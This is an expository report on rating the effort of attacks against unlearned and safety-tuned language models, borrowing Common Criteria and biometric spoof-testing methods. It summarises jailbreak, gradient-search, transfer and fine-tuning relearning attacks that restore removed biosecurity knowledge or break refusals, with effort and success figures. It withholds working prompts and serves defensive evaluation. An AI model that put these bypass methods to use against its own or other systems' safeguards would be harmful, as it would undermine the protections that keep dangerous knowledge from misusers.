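An attack that is very hard to invent may be very easy to copy. *Description of metrics for the evaluation of vulnerabilities to direct attacks* (Tekampe, Merle and colleagues, 2014) therefore splits attacks on biometric systems into two phases, a method taken from smart-card evaluation. The work was part of BEAT, an EU-funded project on biometric testing.

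**Identification** means creating an attack and showing that it succeeds. It can produce step-by-step instructions. **Exploitation** means repeating the attack with those instructions, and a different person may do it.

During identification, someone attacking a fingerprint reader looks for a "golden fake", a recipe that fools the reader within a few attempts in almost every case. Tekampe and colleagues point out that a reader can recognise 99% of fakes and still be fooled by one golden fake every time. For exploitation, they rate an attack that needs one to three tries as easy, five to ten as medium and more than 50 as difficult, but they leave the point values to a later document.

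They also require evaluators to rate every plausible way to carry out an attack and keep the lowest score, because attackers choose the easiest route. On Common Criteria's scale, a layman who needs three months scores 10 for time and expertise together, and a proficient attacker who needs one day scores 3, so evaluators would use the 3 if the other factors are equal.

The golden fake appears earlier in Common Criteria's *Characterizing Attacks to Fingerprint Verification Mechanisms* (2011), which contains worked scores for both phases.

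| Attack on a fingerprint reader | Identification | Exploitation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviving a print left on the sensor, for example by breathing on it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fake finger from a mould, no liveness detection | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fake finger from a mould, with liveness detection | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Fake finger rebuilt from the reader's stored data | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Feeding in many fingerprint images electronically, no limit on tries | 14 | 10 | 24 |
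| The same, with a one-hour lockout after three tries | 14 | 17 | 31 |

These totals cover both phases, so the guide uses higher bands, with Basic running up to 19. They are not comparable with totals from the 2022 handbook.

Rebuilding a fingerprint from stored data shows how far the phases can differ. It would take an expert more than six months to write the software, but a layman with the software could use it within a day. The lockout has the opposite effect, because it slows every repetition and stretches an attack of about an hour to an estimated 39 days.

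Limits on queries could do the same for a hosted language model, as long as attackers cannot open more accounts. They would have no effect on a model that people can download.

### The same factors for a language model

The translation below is drawn here and does not come from a standard.

| Factor | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Minutes spent rewording a question | Months spent devising a new attack, including failed attempts |
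| Expertise | Someone who can type a question | A researcher who can design an optimisation method |
| Knowledge | The developer's public description of the model | The forget set, or weights that only a few employees can obtain |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited tries on a downloaded copy | A hosted model whose operator limits queries and closes suspicious accounts |
| Equipment | A laptop | A computing cluster that few organisations own |

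Take a model that has unlearned the novelist's birthplace, and suppose that each of the following attacks would work.

| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layman rewords the question | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Basic |
| Expert optimises an input, open weights | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 | Enhanced-Basic |
| Expert optimises an input, closed weights | 1 | 6 | 11 | 0 | 4 | 22 | High |
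| Proficient user runs a text-only search on the hosted model | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 | Basic |

Closing the weights doubles the score for the expert's optimisation if the evaluator classifies them as critical knowledge, because the attacker first has to obtain something that only a few people inside the company can reach. Classifying them as sensitive knowledge instead would bring the total to 18, which is Moderate. Counting them as both critical knowledge and difficult to access would bring it to 32, which is Beyond High. Testers should agree on one classification in advance and avoid counting the same obstacle twice.

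The equipment score is also debatable. If anyone can rent the necessary processors by the hour, an evaluator could classify them as standard equipment. The open-weights attack would then score 7 and drop into the Basic band.

Closing the weights may not improve the model's rating. As long as the layman's rewording works, the rating depends on that attack's score of 0. If the developer fixes this weakness, an attacker could still try a text-only search such as REBEL, which doesn't need the weights.

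An attacker could also optimise an input on an open model and try it on a closed one. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, tested this on models tuned to refuse harmful requests. Text optimised on a model with half a billion weights made a model with 8 billion weights comply with 15% of requests. They treated the larger model as closed, although its weights are public.

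Evaluators must also decide what counts as a successful attack. Under Common Criteria's fingerprint guidance, a fingerprint reader fails if testers find a golden fake that opens even a few accounts, whatever the overall success rate. This rule would be too strict for the removal claim, because a model that never learned the birthplace will sometimes guess it. An attack should count only if it succeeds clearly more often on the unlearned model than on a retain-only model, and keeps succeeding when the tester repeats the prompt.

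### Copying a prompt

Making a fake finger takes materials and some skill, and Henniger and colleagues note that some fakes become useless after a while. Anyone can copy a prompt for free, and it does not wear out. Once someone publishes a working prompt, the exploitation score for repeating it on an open model is 0, however long the prompt took to find.

How much this matters depends on the target. If the target is a phone number, the first attacker can publish it and nobody needs to attack the model again, so the identification score is more relevant. If the target is a skill or a long text, many people may want to extract different parts of it, so the effort of repeating the attack matters more.

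A published prompt may also work for only one question. REBEL tunes its prompts to each question, so someone who wants the answer to another question has to run the search again, although they can reuse the software. The counterpart of a golden fake would be one recipe that works for nearly all the removed material. The closest example so far comes from Jang and colleagues, who used irrelevant foreign-language text to undo most of ELM's effect on biosecurity questions.

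*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) includes a simulation in which someone releases a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past an AI system's safeguards on almost any request. Before the release, the safeguards slow attackers down. Afterwards, each attacker keeps the progress already made and continues as quickly as if there were no safeguards. A golden prompt for an unlearned model would similarly reduce the effort an attacker needs, from the effort of identification to the effort of exploitation.

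### Attackers who use AI

Under Common Criteria, one factor can substitute for another. Expertise or equipment may save time, and people with little expertise can use attack tools that others have made and shared. AI agents could reduce the need for expertise much further. If an agent can read a paper on an attack, write the code and run the search, the person directing it may need none. The open-weights optimisation would then score 1 for time and 4 for equipment, a total of 5 instead of 11.

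Language models already do part of the work of an attack. REBEL uses one to write its prompts, and Ehghaghi and colleagues used one with 7 billion parameters to rewrite theirs. To measure how much more an agent can do, testers can give it the public information about a model and a fixed budget, then record what a person still had to contribute. Testers should name the agent in the rating, because a better agent may lower the rating a few months later.

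### How ratings age

Publication alone can greatly reduce the effort an attack needs. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) estimates this effect for attacks on the control units in cars, including one in which an electromagnetic pulse disrupts the check that a unit runs on its start-up or update software.

They gave the first person to carry out this attack 27 points: 17 for up to six months' work, 6 for expertise and 4 for equipment. Someone following the published procedure would need the same expertise and equipment but would finish within a week, and so scores 11, the same as the open-weights optimisation above. On Common Criteria's bands, publication moves the attack from Beyond High to Enhanced-Basic, although the hardware has not changed. The car industry's scale rates feasibility instead of difficulty, so the attack goes from "very low" to "high".

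The size of the drop comes partly from the scale, because the points for time jump from 4 for one month to 17 for six. Breier and Hou also chose the levels themselves on the basis of published attacks and did not time any attackers. But the direction of the change is hard to dispute, and they draw two rules from it that also suit unlearning:

- Evaluators should rate an attack for a follower who has the published method, unless there is evidence that each new target requires the original work again.
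- Until a developer has suitable evidence that a product resists an attack, the rating should give no credit for resistance.

They also do not count secrecy as resistance without evidence that attackers need the secret information and cannot recover it from another copy of the product. A developer who releases an unlearned model's weights should therefore assume that attackers will work out which unlearning method it used.

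Breier and Hou also compare attacks in a way that avoids arguments about points. One attack dominates another if it can cause all the same damage and does not need a higher level on any factor. The layman's rewording dominates the expert's optimisation, since both reveal the birthplace and rewording does not need a higher level on any factor. The developer should deal with the rewording first and then reassess the optimisation, which may by then be the easiest attack left.

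### Measuring effort in computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort by counting the arithmetic operations an attack uses. A language model with *N* weights needs about 2*NL* operations to process *L* tokens, and computing gradients takes about 4*NL* more. Counting operations lets evaluators compare very different kinds of attack, whatever hardware they run on.

They tested ten models with three kinds of attack, allowing up to ten steps per request. One attack puts the request into ready-made templates, another has a second model rewrite it, and the third uses gradients to optimise a string of tokens added to the end of the request. The table gives the average computation, in trillions of operations, that each attack needed to succeed on half of the 200 requests.

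| Model | Templates | Rewriting | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Tulu 3, after its first stage of fine-tuning | 52.4 | Never | Never |
| Tulu 3, after all its training | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |

On the larger Qwen model, gradient search used about 18 times as much computation as templates and still succeeded less often by the tenth step (73% against 94%). Making the model larger increased the computation needed for gradient search 20-fold, but for templates less than threefold. A developer who tested only gradient search would greatly overestimate how much a larger model improves security.

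The method's totals are described as including the operations used by a judge model with 8 billion weights, which reads around 2,000 tokens at every step. By the formula above, the judge uses about 32 trillion operations per step. Several totals in the table are lower than that, so they do not match the description, and only the large differences between totals are safe to rely on.

Common Criteria's scale would not show these differences. Gradient search took 3 to 10 hours for all 200 requests on one graphics processor, and the other two attacks took an hour at most. All three took less than a day, so they score 0 for elapsed time. Measuring computation, however, leaves out human work. The templates took little computation to run because other people had already invented them, so that figure reflects the effort of exploitation but little of the effort of identification. A tester should report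 both the points and the computation.

The experiments measured refusals, and their measure of effort, the computation needed to reach 50% success, would have to change before anyone used it for unlearning. A long enough search also draws correct guesses from a model that never had the target, so a better measure would be the computation needed to reach a normalised recovery of 0.5. In the invented example described earlier, the adaptive search passed 50% success but never reached a normalised recovery of 0.5.

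### Pass marks for fingerprint and face readers

Biometric laboratories limit the effort allowed for an attack and set a maximum success rate. The table compares the full-system tests in *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison* (2022) by iBeta, a testing laboratory. The FIDO Alliance is an industry group that sets standards for logging in without passwords.

| Test | Effort allowed | Species | Presentations | Highest success rate allowed |
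|---|---|---|---|---|
| iBeta Level 1 | $30 of materials per species | 6 | 360 | 0% |
| iBeta Level 2 | $300 of materials per species | 5 | 300 | 1% |
| FIDO Level 1 | Layman, standard equipment | 6 | 2,100 for both levels | 15% |
| FIDO Level 2 | Proficient attacker, specialised equipment | 8 | 2,100 for both levels | 7% |

iBeta also limits time. According to Biometric Update's *Suprema’s BioStation 3 gets biometric PAD Level 1 conformance stamp from iBeta*, Level 1 testers get eight hours per species and work with volunteers who willingly provide their biometrics.

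iBeta presents its two levels as part of ISO 30107 but also explains that ISO standards set no limit that would amount to certification. Its 0% and 1% limits are therefore not ISO pass marks. ISO/IEC also excludes the overall security of a system from the scope of Part 3, so a product can conform to the standard's testing method and still be insecure in other ways.

The two schemes use similar fakes at their lower levels, such as photographs, but one allows no successful attacks and the other allows 15% to succeed. These limits are hard to interpret without the size of the test. iBeta's Level 1 has 60 presentations per species, and 60 failed attacks in a row are still compatible with a true success rate of nearly 5%. But if the presentations were independent, a system with a true rate of only 1% for every species would have less than a 3% chance of getting through all 360 without a successful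 attack.

A 0% limit becomes harder to meet as the test gets larger, which gives developers a reason to prefer small tests. Setting a limit on the upper end of the confidence interval removes this incentive, because more testing narrows the interval and helps a good system pass.

Combining results across species can also hide a weakness to one of them. A 1% limit over 300 presentations allows three successes. If all three came from one species with 60 presentations, that species would have a success rate of 5%. iBeta's limit would be stricter if it applied to each species separately, because it would allow no successes in 60 presentations.

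Laboratories add levels as attackers improve. Biometric Update's *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up* reports that the laboratory iBeta has introduced a Level 3 test for sophisticated, targeted attacks, starting with face recognition. Several companies had attempted it by the time the identity firm Yoti became the first to pass, according to Biometric Update's *Level 3 PAD test from iBeta sets the bar for biometric liveness*. An older Level 2 result is no evidence of how a product would do at Level 3.

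### A pass mark for unlearning

A pass mark copied directly from biometrics would fail a perfectly unlearned model. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, a retain-only model revealed the answer to 23.75% of TOFU questions that named the author. A perfectly unlearned model would do about the same, which is above even FIDO's 15% limit.

For a resistance claim, the limit should apply to the raw recovery rate, and for a removal claim, to the gap between the unlearned and retain-only models. A developer who claims removal could, for example, set this pass mark before testing:

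*No attack species that requires 9 points or fewer draws out the target more than 5 percentage points more often than it does from a retain-only model. At most 3% of the bona fide queries that the original model answers correctly fail after unlearning.*

The 5-point limit would apply to the upper end of a 95% interval for the worst species. If both models answer about 24% of questions correctly, the tester needs roughly 560 independent questions per model for a 5-point margin of error. The numbers 9, 5 and 3 are only examples. A developer removing dangerous knowledge would want a higher limit on effort, and one who plans to release the weights should include attacks on embeddings and weights as well as typed prompts.

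### What to report

A report on an unlearned model should contain the plan fixed before testing, along with the following:

- **The exact system tested,** including the version of the weights, the sampling settings and any filters.
- **The five factor levels for each attack species,** once for the person who first finds the attack and once for a follower. The total alone is not enough, because readers may disagree about one factor. Breier and Hou cite earlier work in which analysts understood the window of opportunity very differently, so two people should rate each attack independently.
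- **The tools and computation used,** including any AI agent and the number of queries.
- **The recovery rates of the original, retain-only and unlearned models,** with intervals, for every species and not only the worst.
- **Failures on bona fide queries.**
- **The pass mark, who set it and when.**
- **Attacks that worked but needed more effort than the limit.** Common Criteria calls these residual vulnerabilities. They do not affect the result today, but they may once the attacks become easier.
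- **Who chose the attacks.** iBeta does not let its clients choose, and picks species that suit the product.

### When to test again

A result should include the date of the last search for new attacks. In *Scheme Note 22* (2022), the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security asks evaluators to search public vulnerability databases again if at least 30 days have passed between the last search and the final report. New attacks on language models appear often enough that repeating the search is sensible for unlearning tests too.

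Breier and Hou would reopen a decision when the design changes, a new kind of attacker becomes relevant, the list of things to protect grows, or someone publishes an attack on a similar component. For an unlearned model, the corresponding events are further training or new sampling settings, a release of the weights, an addition to the forget set, and a new attack on the same unlearning method. A more capable AI agent should also prompt a new test, because it can lower several factors in the effort rating at once.

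Retesting helps less once the weights are public. A developer can replace a hosted model that fails a test, but cannot recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Breier and Hou face a similar problem with cars, which stay on the road for more than a decade, so they rate hardware on the assumption that attackers will have instructions published later. The developer of an open-weight model should leave a similar margin in the pass mark for future attacks.

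### Which details to withhold

Testers can publish everything when the removed knowledge is harmless, such as facts about fictional authors, so that others can check the work. If the knowledge is dangerous, readers could use a working prompt to exploit the weakness the test found. The public report should then give the type of attack, its factor levels and the aggregate rates, but leave out the prompts, the optimised embeddings and the model's answers. The tester can share these in confidence with the developer and a second tester, and can also publish a cryptographic hash of the withheld file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file later.

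If the target is a private person, the report should also withhold their name, because publishing it would reveal what the developer removed. Raters should not assume that withheld prompts will stay secret, since another attacker may find them independently.

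## Applying the protocol to safety-tuned models

Most chatbots that decline a request still have the knowledge to answer it. Their developers used safety tuning, which teaches a model to refuse, and many added filters that check prompts and replies. Testers can attack such a product with the same kinds of prompts, budgets and judges they use on an unlearned model, but a correct answer shows that the product failed to refuse, not that its developers failed to delete the knowledge.

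Suppose a publisher trains a model on an unreleased novel. Editors use the model to check the plot, while readers use a public version that should discuss the characters but refuse to reveal the ending. The publisher can make the ordinary-use claim or the resistance claim for the public version, but not the removal claim, because the editors need the model to know the ending.

### What to compare the results with

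Testers need a retain-only model when a developer claims the target is gone. The publisher makes no such claim and wants to know how often readers get the ending, so the raw rate is the main result.

Testers can measure how much an attack adds by also sending plain requests to the same product. They can also compare the replies to the attack with those of a version that has no safeguards. In a similar comparison, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute found attacks on every system it tested that drew out prohibited information almost as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would give it.

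This comparison matters because a model can stop refusing and still give a useless answer. Suppose the editors' version gives the real ending 95% of the time, while the public version, under attack, describes some ending in 90% of its replies but the real one in only 38%. Checking only for refusals would greatly overstate how often the attack recovers the real ending.

### Testing the model alone and the whole product

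The biometric standard requires a report to state which level of a system the laboratory tested. *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (2024), the standard's entry on the Czech portal Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh, describes the levels in detail. A detection subsystem shows the tester an explicit verdict on each presentation. A data capture subsystem may combine fake detection with quality checks, so when an iris scanner rejects a fake eye, the tester may not know why. A full system also compares the sample with a stored one.

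A chatbot's filter corresponds to the detection subsystem, and the model and its filters together correspond to the full system. The model alone is most like the comparison stage, because a prompt that passes the filter still has to get an answer from the model, just as a fake finger that passes the detector still has to match. Testers of hosted chatbots often have the same problem as testers of the iris scanner, because they see a refusal but can't tell whether the filter or the model produced it.

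The invented figures below show how much the results can differ. The tester sends 1,000 attack inputs of each type to the publisher's model, with and without its filters.

| Number of attack inputs | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone reveals the ending | 400 | 100 |
| Input filter lets the prompt through | 100 | 900 |
| Prompt gets through and the model reveals the ending | 10 | 90 |
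| Output filter also misses the ending | 2 | 72 |

Species A has a higher recovery rate than the other species on the model alone (40% against 10%), but a lower one on the full product (0.2% against 7.2%). Multiplying the separate failure rates of the model and the input filter would have overestimated the product's rate for species A. If the two failed independently, 40 prompts of species A would have passed the filter and worked, but only 10 did. The filter recognises most of the wordings that work on the model.

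The full-system rate applies to people who use the hosted product. If the publisher released the weights, the rate for the model alone would be a better estimate, but still too low. The UK AI Security Institute notes that people who have the weights can switch off the filters and cheaply remove the trained refusals.

Anthropic sells the same underlying model at two levels of protection, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. A low recovery rate for Fable is therefore not evidence about Mythos.

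### The MLCommons benchmark

*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, October 2025) presents a draft benchmark for MLCommons, an industry consortium. The researchers sent 1,200 plain requests in 12 categories of harm to 39 text systems, then used a range of tactics to turn each request into several attack prompts. On average, 79.89% of replies to the plain requests were safe, compared with 60.07% of replies to the attacks. Every system did worse under attack. On a five-grade scale, 29 systems fell by one grade and six by two.

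The size of this drop is uncertain because the judge makes errors. Goel and colleagues checked it on 921 items that they had also turned into attack prompts. It passed 17.1% of unsafe replies as safe and flagged 29.7% of safe replies as unsafe. At those error rates, a system that gave only safe replies would score 70.3%, yet the systems averaged 79.89% on plain requests. The judge must therefore have flagged a smaller share of safe replies on plain requests than it did in the check, and this difference may account for some of the drop. If the measured error rates hold for the attack prompts, the true share of safe replies under attack was about 81%. The true share for plain requests is unknown, so this correction does not rule out an effect from the attacks.

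The benchmark also gives every tactic equal weight. Two tactics had a large effect overall and one had almost none. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that weak tactics dampen the combined score. All but one tactic lowered at least one system's score by more than 30 points. A buyer would want each system's worst result, but the published results identify neither the systems nor the tactics. They also cover only open-weight models, so the averages are a poor guide to the leading hosted products.

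Goel and colleagues say that their grades do not assess risk, since an attacker needs to succeed only once.

### Counting tries until a refusal fails

*Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, May 2026) measures how many tries it takes for a model's refusal to fail, which a success rate does not show. It uses survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until a disease returns, but counts tries instead of time. Topol sent 60 harmful requests to each of three small open models and repeated each request word for word until the model complied or ten tries had passed.

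The share of requests that have not yet succeeded after *t* tries is

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × … × (1 − *d*ₜ/*n*ₜ),

where *n*ᵢ is the number of requests still unsuccessful before try *i* and *d*ᵢ is the number that succeed on it. The ratio *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ is called the hazard. The formula is most useful when testers abandon some requests early, because those requests still count for as long as they ran.

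| Model | Unsuccessful after 5 tries | Unsuccessful after 10 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 97% | 93% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 92% | 90% |
| Phi-3 Mini, 3.8 billion weights | 57% | 48% |

Phi-3 Mini was clearly the weakest, while the gap between the other two could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.48). Some of the more detailed results are based on very little data. For example, Topol gives Llama's median time to failure on misinformation requests as seven tries, but only one of those 20 requests succeeded.

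Phi-3 Mini's hazard fell over the ten tries. Topol interprets its early peak as a critical window in which the model's safeguards weaken, and suggests closer monitoring or resetting the conversation during that window. A simpler explanation is that the easy requests succeed early and leave the hard ones behind. Suppose half the requests have a 50% chance on every try and the other half never succeed. The hazard is 25% on the first try, 17% on the second and 10% on the third, although no request's chance has changed. If every try starts a fresh conversation, as Topol's protocol suggests, earlier tries can't weaken the model's safeguards because the model has no record of them.

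The judge's accuracy matters more in this design than in a single-try test, because one false alarm ends the count for that request. Topol's judge matched human labels in 76.5% of 749 cases.

### Expert hours and dollars

Other testers measure the effort of finding a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on many requests. The UK AI Security Institute times how long its own experts take to find one. *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), by Davies, who leads the institute's team that attacks safeguards, gives further figures, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a more recent test. The research organisation FAR.AI estimates what an attacker would have to spend. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as cyber attacks.

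| Source | System and subject | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, systems from 2024–25 | A leading system, biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| | Another, released six months later, biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| Davies, December 2025 | Biological misuse | 5 hours |
| | Other harmful content | 10 minutes |
| The Star, May 2026 | OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, hacking advice | About 6 hours |
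| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, July 2026 | Grok 4.5, all domains tested | $58 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

The institute's two timed attacks on biological safeguards show why effort is worth reporting alongside success rate. The expert broke the older system with a publicly known weakness but had to invent a new attack for the newer one, which took about 40 times as long. Both attacks worked about equally well, so success rates alone would make the two systems look the same.

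Common Criteria would give the two attacks the same points for time, since both took less than a day. Testers should also report how many hours each attack took and who carried it out, because the institute expects a novice to need far longer.

FAR.AI's prices leave out the work of building its attack toolkit, which recombines known techniques automatically. They are also based on an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, an expert's help multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten.

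Searches that find nothing are also informative. Anthropic reported that outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5's filters in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. If discoveries came at a steady rate, this result would be compatible with one about every 330 hours. A narrower technique led the US government to impose export controls, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new filter blocks it in over 99% of cases. An attacker who can keep trying may still get through.

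Effort is only part of how serious an attack is. In a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, Anthropic adds up four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- how many different tasks it works on;
- how easily someone who knows the technique can use it;
- how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The last two roughly match the effort of exploitation and identification, but the scale is reversed, since a high score means an easy attack and a high attack potential means a difficult one.

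### Refusing harmless requests

Filters also block some legitimate questions. In the publisher's case, adding filters to the model cut the worst recovery rate from 40% to 7.2%, but it might also have raised refusals of harmless questions from 10 to 60 per 1,000.

Some of these refusals are deliberate. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of requests that it would prefer to allow but blocks to make sure it catches harmful ones. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Because a developer can adjust the margin, testers can measure both errors at several settings and show how many more requests from ordinary users are blocked for each reduction in attacks.

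The choice of harmless questions strongly affects the result. The biometric standard gives the example of a manufacturer that defines normal use of a fingerprint reader as use with clean fingers. Testing only people with clean fingers would miss many wrongful rejections, because these can be most common among users who barely meet the manufacturer's specifications. For the publisher, a similar borderline question would be how the novelist's previous book ended. For cybersecurity filters, Anthropic's list of benign uses includes fixing known flaws in code and asking about historical vulnerabilities.

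The standard also calls for a larger number of genuine presentations than the "Rule of 30" requires. Under this rule, a tester needs at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. If a chatbot wrongly refuses 1% of harmless questions, the tester would need to ask about 3,000 of them to get 30 errors.

### Why a rating applies to one version

ISO/IEC warns that even slight changes to hardware or software could make earlier measurements of a biometric system useless. Hosted chatbots change often, sometimes without a new name. FAR.AI published its estimate of over $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 on 29 July 2026. Nine days later, Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce wrongful refusals, while still barring work in areas such as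 virology and toxicology. The change may not have made attacks easier, but FAR.AI's estimate covered biological misuse, so only a new test could show whether the estimate still held. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and released version 5.2 in November.

The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between a model's score on a difficult science test and its resistance to attack (*R*² = 0.097). Resistance depended mostly on how much work the developer had put into safeguards, so testers can't assume that a more capable successor is harder to attack.

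A jailbreak's severity rating can change even if the model's output stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe before anyone else could find the flaw. Scanners now detect it, so the output gives an attacker nothing new and the rating drops to zero.

For each new version, testers should rerun the attacks that worked before and then search for new ones with the same budget. Rerunning only the old attacks would mostly show whether the developer had blocked those particular prompts.

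## What input tests miss, and which removals hold up better

No input test can cover every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ different prompts of 20 tokens. As Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, the worst behavior found in an input test is therefore only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave.

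Adding more prompts does not fully solve the problem, because a model can behave almost exactly like one that never learned the target and still retain some of it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this with small models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages until the two almost matched. Comparing their outputs on such text would have suggested that the Korean was gone. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. The same thing happened with a model that had apparently lost multiplication and division.

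### Early retraining tests

A relearning attack is fine-tuning that brings back a removed target. It is one kind of model tampering, meaning any attack that changes a model's weights or hidden representations.

In an early study, *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) took a model that had unlearned Harry Potter and fine-tuned it on general information about the series. The model then reproduced memorised passages word for word.

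*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that training unlearned models on only ten examples, all from the retain set, restored much of their accuracy on biosecurity questions. Accuracy rose from 29.9% to 61.6% for a model unlearned with RMU and from 29.5% to 52.7% for one unlearned with NPO, compared with 64.4% for the original model. A model trained to refuse such questions went from 27.9% to 57.0%, so unlearning held up about as badly as safety tuning.

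They also tried to read the answers from the RMU model's hidden representations and got at most 31.8% right at any layer. A tester who relied on that method would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

### Attacks through inputs and through weights

Che and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack on a larger scale. They used eight unlearning methods to remove biosecurity knowledge from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, and saved eight versions for each method. They added one published model and tested all 65 with five input attacks and six tampering attacks. The table gives accuracy on biosecurity questions for the best version from some of the methods. The last column is a score for conversation, out of 1.

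| Method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Representation rerouting, also known as circuit breaking, pushes the hidden representations of harmful text away from their original directions. The best input attack against it gained only two points, but tampering gained 40. TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, was the only method that largely withstood tampering, but its models could barely hold a conversation.

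None of the fine-tuning attacks took more than 16 steps or 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points.

Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering could help predict the success of input attacks that nobody has thought of yet. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best input attack. The UK AI Security Institute then ran an attack that it kept secret from the other researchers, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Resisting fine-tuning is therefore a good sign that a model will resist unfamiliar prompts, but the five exceptions show that it is no guarantee. The evidence is also limited because all 65 models come from one Llama model and most are versions of the same eight edits.

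Results for safety-tuned models are similar. Che and colleagues attacked nine models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests, and found that tampering could break all the refusal methods. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, trying 40 settings for each pairing of model and tampering method. In its worst case, every model scored above 0.74 out of 1 for harmfulness while losing at most 10% of its score on a test of general ability.

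### Does retraining teach the target again?

The main objection to these tests is that fine-tuning can teach a model something new. If a tester fine-tunes a model on an article about the novelist and the model then answers "Lisbon", it may have learned this from the article. *BLADE* (2026) reports an unlearning method that earned near-perfect forgetting scores on TOFU, but those scores got worse when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the forget set. That set contains all the answers, so the test can't show how much the model had kept.

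To interpret the speed of recovery, testers need to know how fast a model would learn the material for the first time. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) provides that comparison by fine-tuning a retain-only model and the unlearned models on the same tenth of the forget set. The retain-only model's extraction strength stayed low throughout. RMU models rebounded, especially after ordinary weight updates, so the small training set alone does not explain their recovery.

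Another answer is to fine-tune on data that does not contain the target. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) had a model unlearn ten TOFU authors and tested it by asking for each author's full name, given details such as a birthplace and date of birth. They fine-tuned the unlearned model either on other questions about the same authors or on requests for the names of different authors. The name requests brought back more of the forgotten names, even though only the answers to the other questions contained those names. The model had to give the whole name exactly, so guessing is an unlikely explanation.

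The form of the questions therefore seems to matter more than their topic. When Yoon and colleagues trained on each set for the same number of steps, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much Harry Potter material as text about Harry Potter did. Results on the BLUR benchmark had suggested that topic mattered more, but those tests used more training steps for some sets than for others. Yoon and colleagues also found that rewording the forget-set questions in many different ways before unlearning is a partial remedy.

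Unrelated data does not always restore removed knowledge. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few samples related to the forget set fully restored the knowledge, but unrelated samples did not. The ten examples Łucki and colleagues used came from a retain set covering neighbouring subjects such as general biology, which may explain some of the difference. *Beyond Forgetting* also reports that fine-tuning on one forgotten field, biology, restored knowledge of another, cybersecurity, which the model could hardly have learned from the biology texts.

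### Training on some forgotten facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, offer the most direct answer to the objection. They start from a strict definition of removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could work out, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let *Y* be the answer and *U*(*θ*) the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete if the mutual information between them is zero,

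*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0,

which means that the weights contain no clue as to which year is right.

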